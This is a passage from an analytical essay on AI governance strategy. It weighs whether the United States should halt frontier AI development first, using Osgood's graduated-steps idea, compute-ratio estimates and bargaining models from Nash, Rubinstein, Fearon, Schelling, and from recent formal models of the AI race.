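Rewards and pressure work best after the two main rivals have agreed, and almost every plan relies on fear to get them to agree. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), written for ControlAI, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Scher and colleagues expect other countries to sign once they understand the risks better. They think a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate a government, but write that neither Washington nor Beijing was concerned enough in mid-2025.

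MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) gives the fullest historical argument for this mechanism. It compares a halt to a wartime alliance between rivals. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia, and the Western Allies fought alongside the Soviet Union against Germany. To fight Japan, China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war that had lasted about ten years. MIRI thinks a similar coalition is possible if either the United States or China becomes fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other has enough doubt to hesitate.

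These cases show that deep distrust does not rule out cooperation, but the list contains only coalitions that formed. Britain, France and the Soviet Union also had reason to fear Germany in the summer of 1939, and their talks failed. The threats in these cases were also easier to see than the threat from superintelligence. Persian and Japanese armies had invaded, and no ally thought it could win by helping the invader and then controlling him. But a government that expects to control superintelligence may see it as a weapon. MIRI concedes that one could reasonably object that the threat is not clear, external or defeatable, but expects it to become clearer with time.

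The wartime cases are also a poor guide to stopping first, because the allies agreed to fight a common enemy and none of them disarmed in the hope that a rival would follow.

Governments that fear AI will still care about who comes out ahead. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that a shared danger does not settle who keeps the lead, who sets the limits or who inspects military sites. Plan A gets China to agree by giving it access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and a place near the frontier. Friedman thinks those are the concessions Washington would be most likely to reject. If a deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment.

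The AI Futures Project spent a lot of effort on China's side of this. According to Astral Codex Ten, the project assumed that America would make wise choices but required its rivals to behave believably. China signs because it has similar fears and because an enforced tie is better than the race it is losing. That is a real argument for why China might accept Plan A, but it assumes away the American politics that Friedman worries about. The argument also weakens if the United States pauses first for long enough, since China would then be catching up without a deal.

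A halt by the leader might help spread the fear. American companies have the most capable models and would probably be the first to see alarming behaviour in them. If the United States stopped while it was ahead, Chinese officials might conclude that the Americans had seen something that frightened them, and examine their own models more closely.

How much stopping first would help depends on what China's leaders already believe. If they were as afraid of superintelligence as MIRI is and trusted American intentions, they could probably agree to a treaty without an American halt beforehand. If they were confident that they could control superintelligence, an American halt would mainly help them build it first. Stopping first could help most if they were worried enough to want a mutual halt but doubted that the United States would ever accept one.

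## The case for small announced steps that invite a reply

A government that stops first risks most of its lead to find out how worried its rival is. A smaller step would test the same thing with less risk. Supporters of this third view think the size, order and reversibility of restraint matter more than who goes first. They argue that the leading government should take a step whose risks it can accept, say that more may follow, and decide how far to go by watching what its rival does.

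### Osgood's rules

The American psychologist Charles Osgood set out the idea in his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, and described it as an arms race in reverse. An arms race can start without any agreement, when one side builds missiles and the other responds. In the words of a passage quoted in *Unilateral Initiatives*, a journal article on the strategy, the arms race "itself is the result of unilateral initiatives by each side". Osgood thought rivals could also de-escalate by responding to each other's steps. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk in which he told students that the great powers' systems were "geared toward response". Later writers have seen his method in President Kennedy's 1963 initiative towards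 the Soviet Union.

Under GRIT, a government first announces a series of steps and says they are meant to reduce tension. Without that announcement, a sudden concession can look to a rival like a trick or a sign of weakness. The announcement gives the rival another explanation in advance and lets it check later whether the government did what it said.

The government then carries out each announced step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. If it waited for a promise, it would be back in an ordinary negotiation, and the rival would not learn whether the government keeps its word.

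Each announcement invites a reply without demanding one. A government that gives in to a demand looks weak at home, but it can answer an invitation when and how it chooses. The reply doesn't have to match the step, so China might answer a limit on American training runs by letting outsiders test its models.

Osgood also wanted every step to leave the government able to retaliate against a nuclear attack and to meet a conventional one. He wanted the steps spread over different fields and places so that they did not all weaken the same defence. If the rival took advantage of a step, the government would respond just firmly enough to undo the gain, then resume the series of steps.

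Finally, the government takes bigger steps only as the rival reciprocates. If the rival doesn't, the government can continue for a while with steps of about the same risk.

A government following GRIT slows down first when a race is already under way. Under tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for repeated games, a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two governments that follow this rule in the middle of a race will therefore both keep racing, even though each would slow down as soon as the other did.

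The side that holds back first loses ground until its rival joins in. Suppose the ranks in the earlier prisoner's dilemma table measure actual gains. While both sides race, each gets 2 per round. A side that holds back alone gets 1, so it loses a point. If the rival then joins in, each gets 3, one more than from racing, so the first side recovers its lost point in one round. After ten unanswered steps, it would need ten rounds of mutual restraint to break even, which is why Osgood wanted the early steps small.

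### The laboratory tests

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist at Ohio University, tested GRIT with several colleagues. Lindskold and Finch (1981), in *Styles of Announcing Conciliation*, had 48 people play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a simulated partner. The partner cooperated in half of the first ten rounds and in all of the last ten. After round ten, one group received a handwritten note saying that the partner would cooperate if the player did. A second group's note said that the partner would cooperate because "it's what we have to do to get our most points". A third group got no note.

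Players who received either note cooperated more than those who received none. The unconditional note, which followed GRIT, worked better than the conditional one. Its advantage was clearest in the last ten rounds, when the partner always cooperated and was easiest to exploit.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that "we are slowing down" works better than "we will slow down if you do". In those last ten rounds, the partner who had sent the conditional note cooperated whatever the player did, and any player who defected could find that out. The experiment therefore didn't test a conditional offer that the partner enforces, which is the kind that supporters of a deal-only approach want. The GRIT note also gave a reason to cooperate, while the conditional note did not, and this may account for some of the difference.

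Another experiment, with 96 people, added retaliation. From round 11, some players faced a partner who announced and carried out a conciliatory strategy, GRIT, that included some retaliation. For the others, the partner kept cooperating half the time. In the last ten rounds, both kinds of partner always cooperated. The results supported the experimenters' prediction that GRIT would produce more cooperation whether the player chose before the partner, after it or at the same time. The players who chose second are the most relevant to AI, because they could see that the partner had cooperated and exploit that without risk. China would be in much the same position after a visible American step.

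Students playing for small stakes are still a poor stand-in for governments. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) had people play eight games with different payoffs, in which one player moves first. Few second movers matched the first mover's choice in all eight games, and most changed their strategy as the payoffs changed. A government that expects superintelligence to settle the balance of power has a far stronger temptation not to reciprocate than any laboratory can create. Lindskold's players also saw every move as it happened and had no generals or voters to persuade. His results make it plausible that the wording of an announcement affects the reply, but they give little idea of how often a state would reply.

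### What the leader can afford

Osgood's rule about keeping strength in reserve limits the United States to what it could safely give up. Parrack thinks that is quite a lot. Under the kind of pacing he has in mind, companies would limit frontier research but continue to deploy AI. He is writing about American national security, not treaties, but the more a leader can safely give up, the more steps it can take before it needs a reply.

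His argument rests on the nine-to-one American advantage in compute, and other estimates are fairly close. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of total compute capacity and China 12%, a ratio of a little over six to one, while Astral Codex Ten put it at ten to one.

Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Extra chips speed up research less than proportionally, so he thinks the American company would do research about 1.9 times as fast (roughly the square root of 3.5) if both used equally capable AI. It could therefore match Chinese research speed with a fraction of its compute and use the rest for safety and security.

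The United States would also have far more compute left for using AI. Suppose it has nine units of compute to China's one, and China puts half a unit into research. If the United States matches that, it has 8.5 units left for using AI against China's 0.5, or 17 times as much, which is also Parrack's figure. If three competing American companies each matched the Chinese effort separately, the United States would have 15 times as much.

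Parrack adds that pacing may slow development less than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give companies time to protect their models from theft, which matters because he considers the American lead illusory as long as China could steal much of it overnight.

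Of the three dangers Parrack considers, a pooled Chinese project does not seem fatal on its own. Each of three equal American companies would still have three times the project's compute, which would make it about 1.7 times as fast by the square-root rule. But in Rhodium Group's worst case, where Washington sells China remote access and Chinese chip production grows strongly, the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls to three by 2030. Each American company would then only match a pooled Chinese project. Pooling would therefore be much more dangerous if export controls also failed.

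If the United States lost its lead by accident, the harm would depend on whether a country that falls behind can recover. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who warns of "losing a lead that is never recoverable" because each generation of AI helps to build the next. This is a problem for Parrack's estimate, which assumes that both sides have equally capable AI. If China's models became better, its researchers would get more out of each chip. *America First*, a Substack essay, treats China overtaking as less of a concern, since slowing American labs may also slow the development of open models elsewhere. Even so, a leader that slowed down would have to watch Chinese progress closely and speed up again before it lost its lead.

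### Four steps for AI

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose measures that could form a graded series of steps. Each AI company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. Companies would then move compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute in capabilities research and 19% serving customers.

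Larsen and Dean wrote their proposal for companies, but a government could turn it into a series of national steps. The table shows one possible version, based on their 64%, Parrack's compute ratio and the square-root rule. It assumes that the Chinese company keeps 64% of its compute in capabilities research throughout.

| American step | Research speed compared with a Chinese counterpart | What the United States keeps |
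| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Publish audited figures on how companies use their compute | 1.9 times | Its full speed, and all its chips |
| 2. Cap capabilities research at 40% of compute | 1.5 times | A lead that is still growing |
| 3. Lower the cap to 15% | 0.9 times | Most of its lead for now, and more compute for customers |
| 4. Stop capabilities research for six months | None | Its chips, its existing models and the ability to restart |

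By these rough estimates, the two companies would do research at the same speed under a cap of about 18%. The American lead would keep growing under a higher cap, and China would catch up under a lower one.

Under Osgood's approach, Washington would announce the first two steps together, with dates, and carry out both regardless of what China did. It would lower the cap to 15% only after some reply, such as audited figures from Chinese companies, and would stop only if China had slowed down too. By then a treaty would mostly formalize what both countries were already doing. Washington could lift any of these limits within days, but it could not recover the lost research time.

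### Too cheap to persuade, too slow to matter

The table also shows why critics doubt that small steps would impress anyone. After the first two, the United States would still be pulling ahead. A government that wanted to win the race could take both steps for show, so they would be weak signals of its intentions. Parrack's argument makes this problem worse, because the easier pacing is for the United States, the less it proves. Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and it would have the same reason to ignore steps that never put the American lead at risk.

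One reply is that the early steps only have to get a small response from China, such as publishing audited figures, which is much easier to ask for than a halt. A long series of steps is also harder to fake than a single one. If Washington kept to its schedule for a year while critics at home demanded more speed, Beijing would have better evidence of American sincerity than the first step could provide.

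The response would still depend on who took the steps. The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), found that the success of unilateral initiatives depends strongly on whether others think the initiating state is genuinely interested in arms control. An administration that talks about AI as a race to win would start at a disadvantage. Domestic pressure, the economy, the wider political climate and how far the weapons have been developed also matter.

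Speed is the harder problem. If announcing a step, carrying it out and getting a reply takes three months, four steps take a year, longer than the American lead in AI models. Replies may therefore come late, although UNIDIR found that unilateral steps can draw them, or lead to formal agreements, even between adversaries who trust each other too little to cooperate on shared interests.

Supporters answer that treaties are usually even slower. In *Nuclear Weapons, Unilateral Steps, and Gradualism*, Heinrich turns to gradual steps because formal multilateral arms control is in trouble. Researchers who studied the method in 1990 and 1991 recommended it because detailed treaties took too long to negotiate. The American and Soviet nuclear cuts of autumn 1991 came within weeks of each other.

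A step can also allow time to prepare later ones. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration as AI improves AI) by about a year. They think this is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want to use the year to set up a more durable regime such as Plan A.

Their estimate applies to the third step in the table. If AI is advancing as fast as Amodei fears, Washington can't spend six months on the first two steps, which would slow research only a little. It would have to start near the 15% cap and risk some of its lead before it knew whether China would reply. This is closer to stopping first than Osgood's rules allow, but less drastic than Lifland's pause. By the same square-root rule, American companies would still do capabilities research at about half their usual speed.

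## What stopping first does to each side's share of a bargain

Bargaining theory offers a way to work out how much of what a country gives up by stopping first would carry over into a treaty's terms, and when stopping first would prevent a treaty altogether.

### Splitting the gains

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash asked how two rational sides would divide the gains from a deal. He started from their no-deal outcomes, which are what each side gets if the talks fail. Formal models call this pair of outcomes the disagreement point. Neither side will accept less than its no-deal outcome, so they are bargaining over the surplus, which is the deal's value beyond the two no-deal outcomes combined.

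Nash set four conditions for a reasonable split. It should leave no gains unused, treat identical sides alike, not depend on the units each side uses to measure its payoffs, and stay the same if an unchosen option is removed. The only rule that meets all four is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains.

When value can move freely between the sides, that rule splits the surplus evenly. If the surplus is S and the leader gains g, the rival gains S − g, and the product g(S − g) is largest when g is half of S. Write V for the value of the deal, and L and R for the leader's and the rival's no-deal outcomes. The leader's share is then

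L + (V − L − R)/2 = (V + L − R)/2

The leader's share falls by half a point for each point its own no-deal outcome worsens, and by half a point for each point the rival's no-deal outcome improves.

Suppose a treaty under which both sides halt is worth 100 points in total. If talks fail while both are racing, the leader gets 30 and the rival gets 10. If talks fail after the leader has halted for good, the leader gets 10 and the rival gets 25, plus 3 more for each month of talks as its companies advance. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how halting first shifts the split toward the rival.

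| Situation | Leader's no-deal outcome | Rival's no-deal outcome | Surplus | Leader's share | Rival's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both are racing | 30 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| The leader has just halted | 10 | 25 | 65 | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| Six months later | 10 | 43 | 47 | 33.5 | 66.5 |

Halting reduces the leader's share by 17.5 points, 10 because its own no-deal outcome gets worse and 7.5 because the rival's improves.

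The rival then gains 1.5 points for every month it stalls, assuming the treaty is worth 100 whenever they sign it. If delay is dangerous, the treaty may lose value as they talk. If it loses more than 3 points a month, the rival's share shrinks with delay, and the rival would do better to sign quickly.

A leader that can restart loses much less. Suppose its pause so far has lost it 4 points and given the rival 3, and that it would resume racing if the talks failed. The no-deal outcomes are then 26 and 13, and the leader still gets 56.5.

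The example assumes that both sides know all the numbers, are equally patient, and can trade chips, inspections or market access to reach any split they like. It also assumes that the rival learns nothing about the danger of AI from the halt, whereas Lifland hopes the rival would.

### Worse terms or no deal

In the table, stopping first worsens the leader's terms but leaves plenty of room for a deal. The surplus grows from 60 to 65 because the leader's no-deal outcome falls by more than the rival's rises. A treaty becomes impossible only if the rival stalls for about 22 months, because the two no-deal outcomes would then add up to more than 100. Someone who cares about getting a halt but not about how the gains are split could accept those terms without much regret.

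That conclusion depends on the leader being able to compensate the rival. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) formally models an agreement to pause frontier AI, and the model's payoffs show what happens when compensation is difficult. These payoffs combine the value of survival, the value of strategic control and the cost of development, using numbers Gan chose for illustration.

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
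| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, rival 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, rival 0.6 | 1.0 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the rival won't pause once the leader has paused permanently. It gets 3.2 by continuing and only 2.5 by pausing too.

Together, the two countries would still gain if the rival paused too, getting 5.0 instead of the 3.8 they get when only the leader pauses. To get the rival to pause, the leader would have to give it something worth at least 0.7. Under the Nash split, the leader would give up 1.3 and keep 1.2, instead of the 2.5 it would have had from a deal made while both were racing.

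Stopping first therefore either worsens the leader's terms or prevents a deal, depending on whether the leader has something else to offer. Chips are the obvious choice, if the leader is willing to lift its export controls.

### When racing endangers the leader

The leader's 30 points from racing depend on how dangerous racing is. Suppose halting gives the leader 10, and racing gives it 60 if all goes well and −90 in a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is p, racing is worth 60(1 − p) − 90p, or 60 − 150p.

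| Chance of catastrophe | Value of racing | What the leader would do without a deal | What a halt takes off its no-deal outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 45 | Race | 35 |
| 20% | 30 | Race | 20 |
| 30% | 15 | Race | 5 |
| 40% | 0 | Halt | 0 |

The earlier example corresponds to the 20% row. Without a treaty, racing and halting are equally good for the leader when the risk is one in three. Above that, the leader would rather halt, and a rival that understands this will not believe a threat to race. The rival already expects to get 25 if talks fail, so the split is 42.5 to 57.5 whether or not the leader has halted. Stopping first gives up very little at this level of risk because the leader's bargaining position was already weak.

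Stopping first could still take away the leader's ability to bluff. If the leader privately puts the risk at 40% but the rival thinks it puts the risk at 20%, the leader could negotiate as if it had 30 points to fall back on, but only until it halted.

These figures hold only if a rival racing alone poses no danger to the leader. That assumption is hard to defend, since losing control of superintelligence would harm everyone. If one racing country is half as likely to cause a catastrophe as two, halting is worth 10 − 50p, and the leader prefers it only if the chance of catastrophe with both racing is above 50%. If one racing country is just as dangerous as two, halting does not reduce the risk. It is then worth 10 − 100p, which is less than 60 − 150p unless catastrophe is certain, so the leader would rather race.

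A shared danger makes a mutual halt more valuable to both sides. But if the rival can cause the catastrophe alone, the danger also makes the leader's threat to race more believable.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) makes the strong version of this assumption. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and if even one accelerates, both face the full expected harm from a catastrophe. Suppose the winner gets 100, the loser gets 20, and a country at the baseline pace has a 25% chance of beating an accelerating rival. Accelerating against a rival at the baseline pace raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, which is worth a quarter of the 80-point gap between winning and losing, or 20. If the expected harm to each country is less than 20, both accelerate whatever the other does, but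 if it is more, they can both settle on the baseline pace.

Even then, the best reply to an accelerating rival is to accelerate. Holding back alone gives up a chance of winning without reducing the danger. In this model, holding back first helps only if the rival responds. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the strategies could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

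High risk can also undermine a treaty after the countries have signed it. In Gan's model, a country deters cheating by being ready to restart its own programme if it catches the other advancing in secret. With the milder risks behind the payoffs above, restarting gives it 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6, so the threat is believable. But Gan calibrates the model to a scenario in which a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, and no amount of monitoring could deter the rival. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause have made a race less deadly.

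### Taking turns and walking out

Nash described a fair split without explaining how negotiators would reach it. In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled a process in which two players take turns making offers, and each round of delay makes any deal worth less to them. A player accepts an offer if it is at least as good as waiting a round and making its own.

Suppose the value to both players shrinks by 10% each round, and the player making an offer can secure a share x. That player must offer the other what the other would get by waiting a round and making its own offer, which is 0.9x. So x = 1 − 0.9x, which gives x = 1/1.9, or about 53%. The small advantage of making the first offer disappears as the rounds get shorter, and the shares approach the equal split in Nash's solution.

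However, each side's share depends heavily on its patience. If each round of delay makes a deal worth 10% less to the leader and only 5% less to the rival, the leader gets about 34%, even when it makes the first offer. With those rates reversed, it gets about 69%. A leader that has halted might well be the less patient side, because its companies are losing sales and its lead is shrinking while the rival's companies carry on. A government that halted out of fear would also want the rival to stop soon.

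Rubinstein's approach also separates two meanings of "if talks fail." One is what each side gets while the talks drag on, which is what the Nash split is based on. The other is an outside option, an alternative that a side can take by walking away. An outside option affects the terms only if it is better than what the side would get by staying in the talks, because otherwise nobody believes that the side would leave. Game theorists call this the outside option principle.

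At present, both countries race while they talk, so the 60–40 split in the first row of the example applies. If both agreed to freeze development during the talks and did equally well under the freeze, they would split the 100 points evenly. The leader's option of leaving to race would not improve its share, because leaving is worth 30 and staying is worth 50.

A leader that halts first expects 42.5 points from the talks, so it can't credibly threaten to walk out and race for 30. A threat to resume racing while still negotiating is much stronger, because racing would change what each side gets during the deadlock and move the split back towards 60–40. Lifland would have the United States resume only once the talks had failed. In this model, the United States would get better terms by setting a date on which it would restart unless the two sides had signed, and by continuing to negotiate after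 restarting.

A long deadlock may also precede any concession. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treats a treaty as two linked problems. States first hold out for the version they prefer, and once one of them gives way, they have to stop each other from cheating. Earlier theorists argued that states cooperate more easily when they care a lot about the future, because the threat of retaliation then does more to deter cheating. In Fearon's model, such states also bargain harder, since they will live with the terms for longer.

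Suppose the two sides are choosing between the 60–40 treaty and the 42.5–57.5 one. Each loses 20 points a year without a treaty and discounts the future by 10% a year. By Fearon's formula, if neither concedes at once, the expected delay is about 1.4 years, or about 2.9 years if they discount the future by only 5%. Both delays are far longer than the American lead. A halt increases what the leader loses each year without a treaty and reduces what the rival loses, so whether it shortens the deadlock depends on which loss changes more.

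Fearon also finds that states have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect that they could not enforce any version of a treaty. In that case, a halt could not start real talks on its own. He also finds that lopsided treaties are harder to enforce, because the side with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat, especially if it would lose little from having no treaty. By improving the rival's outcome without a deal, a halt could leave only treaties that favour the rival.

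### When power shifts during and after the talks

The monthly gain of 3 points in the example is a shift in power, and such shifts cause a problem that good terms alone cannot solve. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) argues that two states may fail to reach a bargain both would prefer because they cannot commit to keeping it. A rising state might be willing to promise not to use its future strength to demand better terms, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger.

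The political scientist Robert Powell later worked out when this leads to conflict. A declining state will accept a deal if the rising one can give it enough now to make up for what it will lose later. If power shifts too far and too fast, the rising state cannot give enough, and the declining one does better by acting while it is still strong.

A leader that halts alone becomes the declining side. After six months of talks, its share has dropped from 42.5 to 33.5, and it knows it will lose another 9 points in the next six months. It can stop the decline by restarting, and the sooner it restarts, the more of its lead it keeps. A leader that halts alone in order to hold talks therefore has a growing reason to break them off.

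A mutual halt might not end the shift, even though neither side is advancing. In Gan's model, both countries keep adding chips during a pause, so a country that cheated later would move faster. A rival that began secretly advancing at the start of the pause would take 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it began after two years, it would take 5.7 months. The visible gap between the two countries' AI models would be the same in both cases.

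As the time to react shrinks, deterrence requires more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to the countries. With Gan's illustrative payoffs, this happens 18.9 months into a planned three-year pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. With the scenario's much higher risks, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1, when the threat to restart becomes believable, to month 10.4.

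These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose freely, so they aren't forecasts. But in the model, the leader has a reason to keep part of its lead until a treaty is in force. If the rival started level with the leader, it would be ahead as soon as it cheated, and an agreement could work only if the rival had to get far ahead to do real damage. If a leader's unilateral restraint lets a rival catch up, the leader may therefore have to concede more to get a treaty and also find the treaty harder to enforce.

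Without a halt, the rival is the declining side. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), warns that a state might attack to prevent an opponent from gaining a disarming advantage, even if that advantage is a fantasy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could reassure such a state by promising not to use powerful AI to violate its sovereignty. Writing that promise into the specifications for American AI systems might help, but current training methods cannot guarantee that the systems would follow it. A halt avoids this problem, since a country does not need to promise restraint in using a system it has not built.

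Fearon's own chapter in the collection suggests that the leader's advantage is smaller than it looks. Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work a person can, will not stop nuclear powers from being vulnerable to each other, so even a country that lost the race could deter an invasion. In the example, a rival with nuclear weapons might get 20 points without a deal instead of 10. The leader's share would then be 55 before it gave up anything.

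### What happened to the argument in climate economics

Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, studied a closely related problem in economics, in which one of two polluting countries cuts its emissions further than its own interest requires, perhaps to set an example. If the countries never sign a treaty, the other responds by polluting more, and total emissions fall by less than the first country's cut. If they negotiate a treaty, the early cut changes what each would get without one. This weakens the first country's bargaining position, so the treaty may have to allow the other more pollution, and total emissions can end up higher than if neither had gone first.

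Hoel's result is the strongest warning in this literature because it concerns what the treaty is meant to achieve as well as how the gains are divided. The equivalent in AI would be a leader that halted and then had to accept looser limits on everyone to get its rival to sign.

Brandt (2013) reached the opposite conclusion by dropping Hoel's assumption that other countries learn nothing new from an early cut. In Brandt's model, a credible cut signals that the damage from pollution is high, so other countries cut more as well and total emissions fall. This happens only if they take the cut as evidence of the damage to themselves. They would have no reason to cut more if they learned only that the first country was unusually vulnerable.

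In the worked example, the leader's no-deal outcome after halting is 10. The leader would get its original 60 points back if the halt frightened the rival enough to lower the rival's no-deal outcome to −10. The rival would have to go from thinking it could live with a failed negotiation to thinking failure would be a disaster. That is a large change of mind, but supporters of a halt are hoping for it.

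*Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) divides a country's response to emissions cuts elsewhere into free-riding on the cleaner air, a shift of polluting industry towards the country that has not cut, and the effects of changes in income. AI has a version of the industrial shift, since customers and engineers could move to Chinese companies. But the comparison with climate is imperfect because Chinese developers learn from American models, whereas a country can pollute without relying on another country's emissions.

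The AI Futures Project judged that a rival about six months behind would need roughly 12 months to catch a halted leader. To fit those two figures, Gan's model has to attribute 81% of the rival's initial progress to knowledge spreading from the leader. That estimate is only as reliable as the two judgements behind it, but if it is roughly right, an American halt would slow China down at first, the opposite of the response Hoel described.

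### Models of the AI race

The recent formal models of AI competition are mostly about whether both sides would stop. None of those described here includes a leader that stops and then negotiates over how to divide a treaty's gains. They are therefore better evidence about how likely mutual restraint is than about its terms.

Their answers depend heavily on what they count as a loss. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so pausing while the rival races always makes a country less secure. The formula leaves out any catastrophe that harms both countries, so no level of danger could make a pause worthwhile. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the opposite premise, that a race to superintelligence would bring on great-power conflict and threaten even the winner's survival, which makes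 the race a stag hunt. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) varies how much harm losing control would do and calculates when each side would pause. In its model, two states choose once, at the same time, whether to race or pause. A state that pauses may still win later, but a state that races has a better chance of winning. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of a catastrophe that hits both states, so a rival that races alone also endangers the leader.

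The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race with moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. The leader has a 75% chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. The harm from losing control is a multiple of the value of winning safely.

| Cost of losing control | Leader | Rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.6 | Races | Races |
| 0.6 to 1.6 | Pauses | Races anyway |
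| 1.6 to 3.7 | Pauses | Pauses if the leader does, and races if the leader races |
| Above 3.7 | Pauses | Pauses whatever the leader does |

The two middle rows matter most for stopping first. In both, the leader prefers to pause regardless of what its rival does, because it is likely to win anyway and wants to win safely. When the cost is between 0.6 and 1.6, the rival takes advantage of the pause. When the cost is between 1.6 and 3.7, the leader's pause makes the rival stop. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states agree about the cost, but Washington and Beijing may not.

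In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two sides that continuously adjust their speed as they watch each other. The two sides are profit-seeking companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable company is ahead of that research.

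Both sides race when the risk is low. When it is high, a leader gains from slowing down briefly, even against a rival that never stops racing, because a short period of safety outweighs the ground it loses. At intermediate risk, racing together and pacing together are both stable, and the effect of slowing down depends on the rival's response. If the rival follows a pacing strategy, it catches up and then slows down too, and both are safe from then on. If the rival always races, the leader gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. In one such case, slowing down reduced the leader's payoff by about 1.5% compared with racing from the start.

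A loss of 1.5% is small, but it comes from one numerical example in which the leader started only slightly ahead. Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If companies keep their best models private for long enough, one of them can build a large lead before the other notices.

Another model, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), compares types of agreement by how much a country would improve its chance of winning by breaking out first. Breaking out becomes less attractive if the agreement has greatly reduced the risk of catastrophe, because the country would lose that safety.

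Gan's simulations give the most direct estimate of what a unilateral pause could achieve. If both countries race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause reduces it to 27% if both countries pause and 29% if only the leader does. The leader's pause achieves almost the whole benefit because the leader continues safety research while it waits, and most of the danger comes in the last few months of development. But these figures assume that the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes. If each has to complete its own development, even a two-year pause by both leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

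The form of restraint also matters. Gan simulated a rule under which the leader slows down whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. When the rival was racing, the rule raised the overall chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slowed the leader just when a less careful rival could catch up.

Under the more favourable assumption, a one-year treaty would reduce the risk by only two percentage points more than the leader could achieve alone. The rival would already get most of the benefit without stopping, so it would have little reason to give anything up for the rest. A longer pause offers larger gains. Two years of mutual restraint bring the risk down to 7%, and the leader cannot wait that long alone without losing its lead. A leader that had stopped first would therefore do better to offer its rival a long pause than a treaty that only matched the pause it had already begun.

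## When tying one's own hands adds bargaining power

In the bargaining models, a leader that halts permanently gets worse terms because it can no longer race. But losing an option can sometimes help a negotiator. The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory of bargaining on this idea, and a supporter of stopping first might hope that it applies to a halt.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller knows about the bet, she can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

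The buyer gains because his bet makes it impossible for him to give the seller what she wants. A country that bans its own AI development does the reverse, because it gives its rival what the rival wanted. The AI equivalent of the buyer's bet would be a law forbidding the president to sign any treaty that doesn't provide for inspections of Chinese data centres. Requiring the legislature to ratify the treaty can have a similar effect.

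### Threats, warnings and promises

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) distinguishes fixing an action in advance from fixing a reaction. A ban fixes an action, whereas the rule "we stop if you stop, and resume if you do not" fixes a reaction, because it makes our choice depend on the rival's. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma table, this dependence gives the rival a reason to stop, provided it believes the rule.

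The rule combines a threat to resume if the rival races with a promise to stay stopped if the rival stops. Schelling would call the first part a warning, because he reserves "threat" for something a player would rather not do when the time comes. In a prisoner's dilemma, a leader whose rival is racing would want to resume, since it gets 2 by racing and 1 by staying stopped. The promise is harder to believe, because once the rival has stopped, the leader could get 4 by racing and only 3 by keeping its word. If the rival expects the leader to race, it will not stop, even if it believes the warning.

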